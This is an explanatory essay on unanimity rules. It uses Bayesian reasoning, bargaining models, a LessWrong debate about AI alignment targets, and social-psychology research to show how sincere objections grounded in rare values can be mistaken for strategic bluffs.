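# Mistaking sincere minority objections for strategic ones under unanimity rules

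## Unanimity rules and why objections get screened

A unanimity rule allows an action only if no one entitled to object does so. The European Union uses such a rule for some of its decisions, as do NATO and the World Trade Organization. People who worry about powerful AI systems have suggested that these systems, too, should act only when nobody affected objects. This gives every affected person a veto, which protects them but also gives them bargaining power, because others will offer something to get it lifted. Whoever administers the rule therefore soon starts to wonder whether an objector really finds the action unacceptable or is holding out for a better deal. An administrator who ignores objections that look like bargaining may dismiss sincere ones by mistake, probably most often when they come from people whose values few others share.

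In a hypothetical case, an AI system manages the water in a valley and may reroute the river only if none of the 1,000 affected people objects. All of them would gain materially from the new course, but only one person objects, saying that the river's course must not be altered. Under this unanimity rule, the river stays where it is.

There are two reasons to give one person a veto. People's values differ, so a plan that most of them like can still wreck something that a few of them care about. A powerful system may also be mistaken about what its plan will do or what people want. A veto helps in both cases because the person whose interests the system has misjudged is usually well placed to notice. When a veto blocks a good plan, people lose an improvement but keep what they had. That loss can be serious, for example if the plan would have protected homes on a flood plain, but it is usually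 easier to put right than the damage from a bad plan, such as moving a river to the wrong place.

"Unanimity" often has a second, much weaker meaning in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. There it means that if everybody has the same favourite option, that option should be chosen. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, uses the word in this sense. Hardly anyone disputes this requirement, but it doesn't apply when even one person in 1,000 disagrees.

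Unanimity also depends on who counts as affected. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) treats unanimity as the limiting case of a threshold rule, where consent, weighted by each person's stake, has to reach 100 per cent. If the analyst assigns someone no stake, that person's consent isn't counted, so a mistake about who is affected becomes a mistake about whether the action is authorised. In the valley, someone would have to draw up the list of 1,000, and leaving the objector off it would dispose of the objection before anyone asked about motives.

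### Listening for "no"

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gave an early version of the idea that an AI should find it harder to get a yes than a no. He asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could give it any goal. His answer was, roughly, whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that those wishes agree. He called this agreement "coherence". It grows as more people actively agree and as they care more, and it shrinks as people disagree.

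He then biased the scheme towards inaction. Coherence should be easier to counter than to create, and preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity towards one narrow outcome. The system should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

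This still falls some way short of an individual veto. Yudkowsky weighed strength and clarity along with numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Arbital's later description of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, goes further and says that even a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be decisive if most people would gain little from hurting them. It is hard to tell how the lone river objector would fare. The objection is strong and the neighbours' gains may be modest, but one in 1,000 is far below 10 per cent.

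The system would also be consulting an extrapolated objector, someone who knows more and has thought for longer, and it might conclude that this improved person would give way. Yudkowsky did not think people should treat each other like that. He wrote that if a friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles it. The tilt towards "no" was also provisional. Later in the same document he made these rules optional, partly because they might require "unrealistic unanimity" before the system could improve its own starting rules.

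### What a veto costs

In the 1960s the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. They answered in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, using two curves that depend on N_a, the number of people in a group of N who must agree before the group can act.

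The first curve, C_i = f(N_a), gives the costs that person i can expect from other people's decisions. It is highest when any single member can act for the group. It falls as N_a, the number of people who must agree, increases, and it reaches zero at unanimity because each person would block any decision that imposed a cost on them. The second curve, D_i = f(N_a), gives the costs that i can expect from the process of deciding, which are time, effort, and the value of failed bargains. It rises with N_a, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule for person i minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it usually requires the agreement of fewer than all N members.

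The second curve bends so sharply because voters become harder to replace as the rule approaches unanimity. If a rule requires six votes out of ten and one voter asks too much, the others can turn to someone else. If it requires all ten, they can't, so each voter has a monopoly on a vote the group needs and can try to get the entire gain from agreement in return for it. Buchanan and Tullock expected the rewards in such a bargain to track the voters' "stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, compares this with a zoning rule under which owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can block a change in land use. Under that rule, a stubborn owner who is offered some compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because the protest may fail if too few others join. If everyone's consent were required, the same owner could hold out for the entire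 gain.

They thought unanimity was sometimes a reasonable choice. Where a collective decision could strip someone of basic rights or property, a rational person may accept very difficult bargaining, or forgo collective action altogether, before giving up something close to a veto. They also noticed that rules near unanimity are hardest to use in deeply divided communities, because people bargain harder with those they don't understand, yet members of these communities have the most to fear from weaker rules. The valley is deeply divided in this way over the river.

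Even when nobody is bargaining, vetoes can together block every option. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which options a society should permit, with guardrails on AI systems among its examples. It cites the economist Hervé Moulin's result that if every group of s voters out of n can block more than a share s/n of the options, then in some cases no option remains permitted. By that measure, one person in a group of 1,000 can safely have a veto over a thousandth of the options, whereas a unanimity rule gives each person a veto over all of them.

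### How people bargain when everyone has a veto

In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) proved a version of the claim about bargaining costs that Buchanan and Tullock had argued mostly in words. In their model, three or more players divide one unit of surplus. At the start of each round, every player can announce a minimum share and try to bind themselves to reject anything lower, as a politician does by promising the public at home never to give way. The attempt succeeds with probability ρ. If it fails, the player has a "loophole" and can accept less. Everyone can see who is bound. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the players vote. If too few accept, they go to another round, and the delay leaves them worse off.

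Under unanimity, the game always has an equilibrium with wasteful delay, in which each player demands so much that a deal is possible only when at most one commitment sticks. If each commitment sticks with probability ρ, the chance of a deal among n players in any given round is (1 − ρ)^(n−1) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). When commitments stick half the time, three players reach a deal in half of all rounds, but ten players do so in only about 1 per cent. No player gains by lowering their demand alone, because to make agreement more likely they would have to drop to the least they would accept anyway, giving up any chance of a larger share.

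An equilibrium with immediate agreement can also exist, but only if commitments are reliable enough that ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n−1)). Below that threshold, someone else's commitment is so likely to fail that a player gains by asking for more and collecting what the other person gives up. The threshold is about 0.63 for three players and about 0.9993 for the valley's 1,000 people, so in the valley every equilibrium of the kind studied involves delay unless commitments almost never fail.

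Any rule short of unanimity removes the problem completely, even a rule that requires all but one to agree. The proposer can now leave out whoever is most expensive, so the players undercut one another until nobody makes an aggressive demand, and they agree at once. An all-but-one rule would get the river moved immediately, which makes it look attractive. But the player left out of the deal in this model merely receives none of the surplus. No decision in it makes anyone worse off than before, and Miettinen and Vanberg say themselves that they have left such costs out. A proposer looking for the most expensive vote to drop would pick the river objector, whom perhaps no payment could satisfy. An all-but-one rule would get its speed in the valley by overriding the one person the veto was protecting. (Other replacements for a strict veto have costs of their own.)

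Nobody in that model pretends, because everyone knows what everyone else wants. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) makes pretending possible. A proposer has one unit to share with two responders, and needs both their votes under unanimity or either one's under majority rule. Each responder privately knows how much the status quo is worth to them, which is either a low value l or a high value h, with equal chances. If the first offer fails, the talks either collapse or, with probability δ, continue to one last offer from the proposer.

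Voting "no" in the first round helps to defeat the offer and gives the proposer information about the voter. Under unanimity, a responder benefits from looking strongly opposed, because the proposer then makes a better second offer. Under majority rule the same vote backfires, since the proposer can drop the difficult responder and pay the other one.

Suppose l is 0.10, h is 0.40, and the talks have an even chance of surviving a failed first offer. Under majority rule, the smallest offer that wins a low-value responder's vote is then 0.05. That is less than the status quo is worth to the responder, who accepts it for fear of being excluded. Under unanimity, the smallest such offer is 0.175, even if the other responder is certain to vote yes. The chance that the talks end in failure is 37.5 per cent under unanimity and zero under majority rule.

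The model doesn't support the conclusion that most objections under a unanimity rule are bluffs. In the equilibrium that Piazolo and Vanberg single out for values like these, the proposer offers one responder 0.40, which that person accepts, and the other 0.175, which is just enough to make bluffing not worth the risk. The second responder therefore votes no only if the status quo really is worth 0.40 to them. The possibility of bluffing leaves everyone worse off, even though the objection the proposer hears is honest.

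Both models also assume that every player would agree for some price and that the surplus is large enough to pay it. Neither applies to someone who thinks the river must not be moved at any price.

### Sincere objections, strategic objections and the screen

An objection is *sincere* if the person would make it even when it could not win them a concession. It is *strategic* if the person makes or exaggerates it to win a concession and would otherwise accept the action. A *holdout* is anyone who withholds consent that others need, for either reason. The term covers both the river objector and a neighbour seeking a payout, though it tends to sound like an accusation.

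An objection is sincere if the person would still make it with nothing to gain, so accepting money doesn't by itself make an objection strategic. A farmer might object to a different plan because it would flood a field. If the farmer would object even when nobody could pay compensation, the objection is sincere, even if the farmer later accepts payment. A neighbour who would welcome the same plan, but refuses only because the others badly need everyone's agreement, is objecting strategically.

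In real cases, motives are often mixed. Buchanan and Tullock's point that each party to a bargain has reason to hide their true preferences also applies to people with real grievances. The farmer may well ask for double the value of the field. The objection is still sincere by the definition above, but a judge who notices the inflated sum may reject both.

A sincere objection isn't necessarily a good one. A note added to the Arbital page in 2023 describes people who would "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic" prefer terrible outcomes for everybody else. Under one proposed bargaining procedure for combining values, 1 per cent of the population with such preferences could take control of the entire future. A designer might reasonably want to overrule these people, but the argument for doing so would have to be about what they want, because they aren't bluffing.

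A *sincerity screen* is any procedure that classifies objections as sincere or strategic and ignores the strategic ones. It could be a formal hearing, an official's hunch or a piece of software. In a *false dismissal*, the screen classifies a sincere objection as strategic and ignores it. In a *false acceptance*, it classifies a strategic objection as sincere, which lets the objector block the action or demand payment. In the river example, a false acceptance means that 999 people lose their gains or pay to keep them, while a false dismissal means that the river is moved despite the kind of objection the rule was meant to protect.

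Buchanan and Tullock proposed something close to a screen. *The Rule of Unanimity* considers a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. They argued that if the damage is real, the neighbours could pay for a device to cut the smoke on terms that everybody would accept, leaving aside the trouble of organising the deal. If no such deal is possible, the harm is "only apparent and not real". This test is fair for harms like dirty laundry, but the river objector would fail it, since one person can hardly buy out the gains of 999 others and may think money is irrelevant. Failing would show only that the others can outbid the objector.

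A judge in the valley would also have other evidence, most of which would seem to suggest a bluff. The objector stands to gain materially from the plan, as do the neighbours, who have all accepted it. The plan is worth a great deal to them, which makes a veto over it valuable. One would expect all of this if the objector were bluffing, but it would be equally true if the objector were sincere. The belief that a river's course must not be altered is also a *rare value*, meaning something a person cares about that few others share or that the judge doesn't know. A judge who has met many hard bargainers and nobody with that belief will probably guess that the objector is another bargainer. Whether that is a good guess depends on how many objectors are bargainers and how many are sincere.

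## Why a rare value looks like a bluff

Even if the judge in the valley knows that four in five objectors are sincere, the judge must also estimate how often a sincere person would say that the river's course must not be altered, and how often a bluffer would say it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these estimates. A judge who starts out trusting most objectors can apply the rule correctly and still become almost certain that a sincere person is bluffing.

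### The river objection in numbers

Write S for "the objector is sincere", T for "the objector is strategic" and R for "the objector raises the river objection". The probability that someone who raises it is sincere is then

P(S | R) = P(S) × P(R | S) ÷ [P(S) × P(R | S) + P(T) × P(R | T)]

P(S) is the probability the judge assigns to an objector being sincere before hearing the objection. The sincere rate, P(R | S), is the share of sincere objectors who would raise this particular objection, and the strategic rate, P(R | T), is the share of strategic objectors who would raise it.

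Suppose the judge thinks that 80 per cent of objectors are sincere and that one bluffer in 50 would use the river as a pretext. If one sincere objector in 50 would also raise it, hearing the objection gives the judge no reason to change their mind. But a judge who has never met anyone with this belief might think that only one sincere objector in 500, or in 5,000, would raise it.

| Sincere rate the judge assumes | Sincere and objects about the river | Strategic and objects about the river | Chance that the objector is sincere |
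|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.016 ÷ 0.020 = 80% |
| 0.002 | 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0016 | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.0016 ÷ 0.0056 ≈ 29% |
| 0.0002 | 0.8 × 0.0002 = 0.00016 | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.00016 ÷ 0.00416 ≈ 4% |

The judge trusts objectors in general equally in the top and bottom rows. The rows differ only in the judge's guess about how many sincere people hold this view of rivers.

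Suppose 1,000 people object at hearings in many valleys, 800 of them sincerely and 200 strategically. If the true rate of the river objection among sincere objectors is 0.02, it comes from 16 sincere people and 4 bluffers. A judge who assumes a rate of 0.002 expects it from one or two sincere people and 4 bluffers, so the judge thinks each of the 20 is probably bluffing and is wrong about 16 of them. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that affects everyone who holds the same value, because the judge has misread the value rather than the person. How sure a judge should be before dismissing an objection depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but few screens would let through an objection with a 4 per cent chance of being sincere.

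A judge can easily be wrong about the sincere rate by a factor of ten. Judges presumably estimate it from the people they know and the objections they have heard before. If 2 per cent of sincere objectors hold the belief about rivers, a judge who has dealt with 40 sincere objectors, drawn more or less at random, has a 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent, chance of never having met one who holds it. After 100 objectors the chance is still about 13 per cent. So a fairly experienced judge may never have come across the belief, and could easily conclude that hardly anyone holds it.

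When a judge doesn't know the value behind an objection, the judge's estimate of the sincere rate falls, but the estimate of the strategic rate stays about the same. The judge can understand wanting a bigger payment without knowing anything about beliefs concerning rivers, and a wish for leverage can explain almost any objection.

But an objection that is easy to explain as a bluff may still be hard to predict, because a bluffer has many objections to choose from. If bluffers chose evenly among 500 possible objections, each would have a strategic rate of 0.002. With a sincere rate of 0.002 as well, the chance that the river objector is sincere is back at 80 per cent. A judge who thinks "a bluffer could well say that" and writes down a strategic rate of 0.02 has not asked how many bluffers would choose that objection over the other 499.

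To find the odds that the objector is sincere, the judge takes the odds before hearing the objection, 4 to 1, and multiplies them by the share of sincere objectors who cite the value divided by the share of bluffers who do. If one sincere objector in 5,000 holds a value and one bluffer in 5,000 would think of claiming it, the objection is as credible as any other. Rarity is evidence of bluffing only if bluffers cite the value more often than sincere objectors do. If they cite it a hundred times as often, the judge who puts the chance of sincerity at 4 per cent is right.

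### Why more evidence may not help

A judge who starts with a bad estimate will correct it as the hearing goes on if they read the new evidence correctly. But they may read it with the same mistaken picture of what sincere people are like.

Suppose the neighbours offer the river objector a generous sum, and the objector refuses. The judge knows about farmers with flooded fields, most of whom would take fair compensation, and so assumes that only 30 per cent of sincere objectors would refuse. The judge also assumes that 60 per cent of bluffers would refuse in the hope of a better offer. The refusal therefore halves the odds that the objector is sincere. If the judge initially put the probability of sincerity at 29 per cent (odds of 0.4), it falls to 17 per cent. If the objector refuses a second offer and the same rates apply, it falls to 9 per cent.

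Suppose that 90 per cent of people who believe the river must not be moved would in fact refuse. A judge who knew this, and who also knew the true sincere rate of 0.02, would start at 80 per cent and multiply the odds by 1.5 after each refusal, rising to 86 per cent and then 90 per cent. Both judges have watched the same person turn down the same money twice, and they are now much further apart than when they began. Experiments on how people read motives bear on which signs judges actually rely on, but the gap here doesn't require a bad habit, because each judge applied Bayes' rule properly to what they believed.

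Seeing many such objectors may not help either. A judge who assumes a sincere rate of 0.0002 expects about 4 river objections from the 1,000 objectors but hears 20. Raising the sincere rate to 0.02 would account for the extra objections, but so would raising the strategic rate to 0.1, since a tenth of the 200 bluffers is 20. The judge can't tell from the count which rate was wrong. A judge who already thinks river objectors are bluffing will probably conclude that there are more bluffers than expected, or that the bluffers have been talking to each other.

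Some evidence can persuade even a judge who strongly suspects a bluff. Suppose the objector wrote a letter about the sanctity of the river ten years before anybody proposed moving it. Perhaps 30 per cent of sincere objectors could produce something like that, against 1 per cent of bluffers. The letter then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 30, which raises a judge who was 4 per cent confident that the objector was sincere to about 55 per cent. The judge doesn't need to understand the belief to see that a bluffer is unlikely to have started ten years early. The lack of a letter is only weak evidence of bluffing, because most sincere objectors in this example can't produce one either. A judge at 80 per cent who learns that there is no letter should fall only to about 74 per cent.

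### Are rare values easier to fake?

A judge has good reason to be suspicious of an objection that nobody can check. A surveyor can check a farmer's claim that the new course would flood a field, but not a belief about how rivers ought to run. Bluffers risk exposure when others can check their reasons, so one would expect them to prefer reasons that nobody can check, and a larger share of those reasons to be strategic. Bluffers also have a motive to exaggerate, since in Piazolo and Vanberg's bargaining model a responder under unanimity gains from looking strongly opposed.

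Suppose that 800 of 1,000 objectors are sincere and 200 are bluffing. If 2 per cent of the sincere objectors and 10 per cent of the bluffers cite the river, then 16 sincere people and 20 bluffers raise the objection, and the chance that any one of them is sincere is 44 per cent. The judge in this case is right about sincere people. Bluffers really are using the belief as cover, and the sincere believers suffer for it because nothing they can say sets them apart. With these figures, bluffs outnumber sincere objections once more than 8 per cent of bluffers choose the river.

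Some suspicion of claims that nobody can check is reasonable, but it is less clear that this suspicion should fall on rare values. A bluffer wants to be believed. If judges have never heard of a belief and tend to doubt that anyone holds it, a bluffer would do better to profess a deep attachment to a childhood home beside the water, which nobody can check either but everybody understands. A bluffer would also have to know about the rare belief or invent it, which is harder than saying something familiar.

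This suggests a way to tell why a judge is suspicious. A judge who doubts the river objection because nobody can check it should be just as wary of the objection about the childhood home. If the judge accepts the childhood home objection but doubts the river one, the judge is reacting to how strange the belief seems, whatever reason the judge gives.

An absolute claim, such as the river objector's statement that no payment could make up for moving the river, is probably only weak evidence of whether an objection is sincere. It is a poor bluff for someone who wants money, because accepting a payment afterwards would be awkward. But Miettinen and Vanberg's players try to bind themselves to reject low offers because that can win them a larger share, and claiming that something is beyond price could serve the same purpose. A bluffer might make that claim and later accept a large enough donation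 to the upkeep of the riverbank.

Bluffers also respond to what judges do. If judges are known to accept river objections without question and to pay well for withdrawing them, the strategic rate will climb. If judges dismiss every such objection, bluffers who know this will switch to something else, because pretending to hold the belief gains them nothing. Those who still raise the objection will then mostly be sincere. A policy of dismissing every objection can therefore be justified when judges adopt it and later become wrong because it has driven bluffers away.

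A judge therefore needs some independent sign that bluffers are using this belief before the argument that it is easy to fake can justify suspicion of the river objector. Suppose one objector receives a large, well-publicised payment, and forty people in the next valley, where nobody had ever mentioned such a belief, then announce that they hold it too. That would be decent evidence of a high rate of strategic objections, though not conclusive, because people who had kept an unpopular belief to themselves might speak up once they saw someone take it seriously.

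The argument becomes circular when the evidence for a high strategic rate is the judge's own list of past dismissals. In the earlier example of 1,000 objectors, 16 sincere people and 4 bluffers object about the river. If the judge classifies all 20 as strategic and everybody else correctly, the files will contain 784 sincere objectors, none of whom mentioned the river, and 216 strategic ones, of whom 20 did. These files would show a sincere rate of zero and a strategic rate of about 9 per cent, more than four times the true figure, and would look like solid experience. Yet the judge never found out whether any of the 20 were bluffing, and the files would have looked the same if none of them had been.

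### Bob, who would rather have no AI

A long exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is often discussed, shows how hard it can be to work out what someone with an unusual value wants, even when nobody would gain by getting it wrong. The exchange grew out of Cederborg's post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, which examines proposals for a powerful AI that would take its goals from billions of people.

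One of these is the bargaining procedure criticised in Arbital's note. It would give power to people who want others to suffer, because people's representatives bargain as though a lottery were going to settle the vote, and everybody else makes concessions to avoid the risk of suffering. One suggested repair would limit the representatives to Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This works much like a unanimity rule, because an option drops out if even one person would prefer to have no such AI. Cederborg argues that nothing would be left to vote on, because in a large enough group, anything a powerful AI might do, including nothing, makes matters worse by somebody's standards.

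A commenter wasn't convinced and offered an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake. The fanatic wants the heretics to be tortured and to get no more cake. A machine can produce twenty more cakes. If eleven go to the fanatic and one to each heretic, everyone gains, because the fanatic enjoys his eleven cakes more than he minds the heretics' nine. The commenter thought some such deal should exist as long as there is enough to share, since fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

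Cederborg answered with a character called Bob (not the Bob in the post). Bob believes that an AI powerful enough to decide the fate of the world has a duty to punish heretics, and that an AI which neglects this duty is unethical. He would rather have no AI than an unethical one in charge, however much cake he gets. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, strongly objects to being punished, and an AI that punishes him is worse for him than no AI. Since Bob considers any AI that spares Dave worse than no AI, the two of them are enough to rule out every option.

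Like Yudkowsky's scheme, these proposals consult extrapolated people, and the commenter doubted that Bob's objection would survive extrapolation, citing his situation and his other attitudes. Heretics already go unpunished, so an AI that leaves them alone doesn't make that worse. Bob tolerates ordinary trade that makes heretics better off. He would presumably let an idle AI exist in return for some punishment of heretics, so his objection can't outweigh everything else. And if there were no heretics, he wouldn't mind an AI that punished nobody. From this last point the commenter concluded that Bob's objection was instrumental, meaning he held it only for the sake of something else he wanted.

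An instrumental objection can be sincere, as when someone opposes a dam because it would kill the fish they live on. The commenter never accused Bob of bluffing, but someone applying a sincerity screen would reason in much the same way. They would look at how a person behaves elsewhere, find that it doesn't fit the objection, and decide that the person must really want something else.

Cederborg replied that the commenter had misunderstood the objection. Bob objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world. Heretics go unpunished with or without the AI, but an unethical AI is in charge only in the first case. Cederborg compared Bob to the many people who would think Allan deeply unethical if he saw a serious crime, could call the police at no risk, and didn't bother. They would have nothing against Allan if there had been no crime, but that doesn't make their disapproval a means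 to some further end. Similarly, Bob has no complaint in a world without heretics because the AI there has no duty to neglect.

This seems right, and it also deals with the point about trade. A baker who sells bread to heretics doesn't decide the fate of the world, so a sincere Bob would tolerate the baker, just as an insincere one would. By Bayes' rule, his tolerance should hardly change the odds that he is sincere, because it is about equally likely either way. It looks like a contradiction only to someone who assumes Bob wants heretics to be as badly off as possible.

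The commenter next summarised Bob's outlook in five statements, one of which was that no amount of good can compensate for a single forbidden act. Cederborg accepted two of the five as values Bob holds and rejected the other three. Bob might well think that a large enough cheque makes up for almost any wrong, but he regards this particular failure as settling what kind of AI it is, much as a person who commits murder remains a murderer whatever they do next. The commenter eventually agreed that Bob's objection does rule everything out if the alternative is a world with no such AI. Clearing up the misunderstanding took several rounds between two people arguing in good faith, one of whom had invented Bob and could say what Bob thought. A judge at a hearing would have less time and could ask only the objector, whose honesty is in doubt.

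Cederborg also argued that Bob's outlook consists of ordinary parts. Many people think that those with the power to act sometimes have a duty to, that getting along with a bad person is itself bad, and that it matters who is in charge. This matters for estimating a sincere rate, because hardly anyone holds exactly Bob's view, but it looks much less outlandish if a judge asks whether a person with common moral instincts could arrive at it. The commenter later cited survey results in which over 16 per cent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Survey answers can be unreliable, but respondents don't win concessions by giving them, so they offer at least a rough check on what people want when there is nothing to bargain for.

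Cederborg conceded that some people who talk like Bob would back down when faced with real danger, but one who wouldn't is enough to block everything. If nine in ten would back down, a judge who dismissed all of them as bluffing would be right 90 per cent of the time but would wrongly dismiss every sincere objector.

### Sincerity and the right to a veto

A designer might also want to overrule Bob, even though he is sincere. He would withhold something from everyone on earth unless an AI punishes Dave, and Dave's interest in not being punished is a strong reason to refuse Bob a veto. If anything, Bob is a bigger problem if he is sincere than if he is bluffing, because no other offer would make him give in.

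Cederborg separates what Bob sincerely wants from whether he should get it. In the exchange, Cederborg warned against adjusting the procedure for working out what people would want on reflection until Bob comes out harmless. It would be better to work out honestly what Bob wants, then give Dave a say over demands that concern Dave. The river objector would fare differently under that approach because that objection, though as absolute as Bob's, doesn't require anybody to be hurt. The other 999 people would just keep the river they have.

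Filtering out malicious objections can still leave a deadlock, because the remaining objections can conflict with each other. The commenter suggested ignoring preferences that others should suffer, and Cederborg responded with Intef and Ahmose, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who disagree about which period had the religion right. Builders once took the stones of an older temple and used them for a newer one, which was later destroyed as well. Intef thinks anyone with the power to do so must rebuild the older temple from those stones, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer temple. Each considers an AI that fails to do so unethical, and would rather have no AI than an unethical one in charge. Neither wishes anybody harm, and either demand would be easy to meet on its own, but together they block everything. Someone who wants the AI to act at all would have to overrule one of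 them, and couldn't justify it by saying that he was lying or cruel.

A strategic objection may still be worth hearing. A neighbour who opposes the new river course only to get a larger payment might correctly point out that it would flood the school. The neighbour has a weak claim to a veto, but the planners should still check the flood risk to the school.

A judge who treats these questions as one will be tempted to call people like Bob bluffers, because that is much easier than explaining why their sincere wishes shouldn't count. It also lets the judge claim that nobody sincerely objected and that the unanimity rule still stands. This might do little harm in Bob's case, because there was a good argument for overruling him anyway. But the same judge can dismiss the river objector in the same way, without finding out whether there is a good argument for overruling that person.

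## What people take as signs of bluffing

People who hear an unusual objection often first ask what the objector stands to lose. The river objector would lose nothing measurable and would even gain from the new course. Many people find that suspicious in itself, and psychologists have a theory about why.

### Objecting with nothing to lose

Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, proposed that Western cultures have a norm that material self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful influence on behaviour. Because of the "ought", anyone who acts without a material reason looks out of place. Miller argued that the norm leads people to act and talk as though they cared more about their material interests than they do.

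The belief produces some wrong predictions. According to Miller's research, as reported in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, college students wrongly expect women to have stronger views than men about abortion, and students under 21 to have stronger views than older students about the legal drinking age.

Rebecca Ratner and Dale Miller tested the "ought" half in four studies, published in 2001 as *The norm of self-interest and its effects on social action*. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science, describes the designs. The first two studies asked undergraduates about a government health plan that would fund abortions. Ratner and Miller counted only women who favoured the plan as having a stake in it. Men favoured it as often as women did, but the women in favour were more willing than anyone else to go to meetings about it, and they worried less about a suspicious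 or angry reception. When asked what they would think of a man or a woman who attended a meeting for or against the plan, students reacted with confusion or anger to men on either side and to women who opposed it.

In the third study, volunteers read that Congress might cut funding that promised to cure a common gastrointestinal illness. Some read that the illness affected only men, others that it affected only women. People opposed the cut at similar rates whether or not their own sex was at risk. But those at risk felt much more comfortable going to a meeting or rally, and worried less that others would question their motives.

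People in the fourth study were invited to help a campaign against a measure, Proposition 174. When the campaign was named "Princeton Opponents of Proposition 174", people with no stake in the measure took part less than people with one. Changing "Opponents" to "Men and Women Opposed" narrowed the gap considerably. People with no stake were also more willing to fill in an anonymous survey than to sign a public petition, even though the survey took longer.

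Observers' reactions matter most to someone judging objections, but only the abortion questionnaire measured them, and it is the weakest part of the work. According to the Wikisum notes, a religious opponent of abortion may believe their own salvation is at stake. Most respondents also favoured the plan, so opponents may have feared a hostile reception because they were outnumbered. The last two studies avoid these problems, but they measured what people expected from others or were willing to do themselves. People can also be puzzled by someone or angry at them without thinking they are lying.

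Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes how puzzlement can turn into disbelief. Someone who admits to a selfish motive has no reason to lie about it, but someone who claims an unselfish motive may be hiding a selfish one. So people tend to believe selfish explanations and distrust unselfish ones. This is reasonable up to a point, but it means a farmer worried about a field is believed more readily than the river objector, even if both are telling the truth.

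People who expect this suspicion may try to avoid it by making unselfish acts look selfish. Charities often raise more when they offer donors a small gift, such as a candle, in return, and Holmes, Miller and Lerner (2002) suggested that the gift lets donors pretend they are shopping. Ylikoski notes that later experiments support other explanations, for example that the gift indicates how much to give. If people do disguise their motives this way, the river objector might tell the hearing that the new course will lower the value of their house. If a surveyor then finds that it won't, the false statement gives the judge a fairly good reason to distrust a sincere person.

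Other sincere objectors may never come to the hearing. The petition result suggests that people with no visible stake avoid public action. If so, a judge will hear fewer sincere objections like the river one than people hold, and will underestimate the share of objections that are sincere even without misreading any.

### How cynical people are about each other

In a trust game, one player can hand money to another, who then either honours that trust or exploits it. Ylikoski reports that 80 to 90 per cent of recipients typically honour it, while the players deciding whether to trust them expect 45 to 60 per cent to do so on average. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) suggested that lopsided feedback causes the gap, because players discover their mistake when they trust the wrong person but not when they refuse to trust a reliable one.

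A judge of objections probably gets similar feedback. The judge is likely to remember an objector who wins a large payment and boasts about it, while a sincere objector whom the judge dismissed can only repeat the objection. Suppose this experience leads the judge to think that 50 per cent of objectors are sincere, when the true figure is 80 per cent. If the judge also assumes the sincere rate of 0.002 and strategic rate of 0.02 from the earlier river example, the judge's estimate of the chance that the river objector is sincere drops from 29 per cent to 9 per cent.

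Better feedback might not correct this. Critcher and Dunning (2011) found that people take selfish behaviour at face value but often reinterpret unselfish behaviour as selfish. People can usually think of a hidden benefit easily, such as a better reputation.

Some evidence suggests that people are not overly cynical. Epley and Dunning (2000) asked people to predict how they and their peers would behave in moral dilemmas, then compared the predictions with what people actually did. The participants predicted their peers' behaviour fairly accurately but were too optimistic about their own. Epley and Dunning thought that people may judge the influence of self-interest correctly when the reward is immediate but overestimate it when the reward is remote. A cash payment for lifting a veto is fairly immediate, so a judge may be quite good at guessing how many neighbours would hold out for one. The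 same judge could still underestimate how many people sincerely share the river objector's belief.

It is also unclear how widely any of this applies. Miller's evidence comes mainly from students in the United States, and Ylikoski, who thinks the norm is a matter of degree, found little comparative evidence about its strength elsewhere.

### Objecting with something to lose

Having a stake can also count against a person. Lin and Small (2012) found that donors personally affected by a cause get less "charitable credit", the perception that a donor is kind and not motivated by self-interest.

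Suspicion of self-interest is a particular problem for marginalized groups, whose members often object to things that affect them directly. The social psychologists Anne Maass and Russell Clark used the term "double minority" for someone who holds a minority opinion and belongs to a minority group. They argued that such a person is less persuasive than someone outside the group who makes the same case, because the audience attributes the opinion to self-interest. Cheryl Kaiser and Carol Miller (2001) asked people to judge a Black student who blamed a failing grade on discrimination. Participants tended to see him as a complainer, even when discrimination was likely.

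No participant in these experiments was asked whether anyone was bluffing, so the results don't show how often people wrongly dismiss sincere objections. But they suggest that the same judge could distrust both the river objector, for having no stake, and the farmer, for having one. Distrusting the farmer for that reason confuses a self-interested objection with a strategic one, since the farmer would object even with no payment on offer.

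### Will the objector accept a price?

The obvious test is to offer money, but acceptance doesn't prove much. A bluffer wants to be paid and should give in once the offer is high enough, but a sincere objector with an ordinary loss, such as the farmer, may give in too. The river objector will keep refusing, and a judge then has to interpret the refusals.

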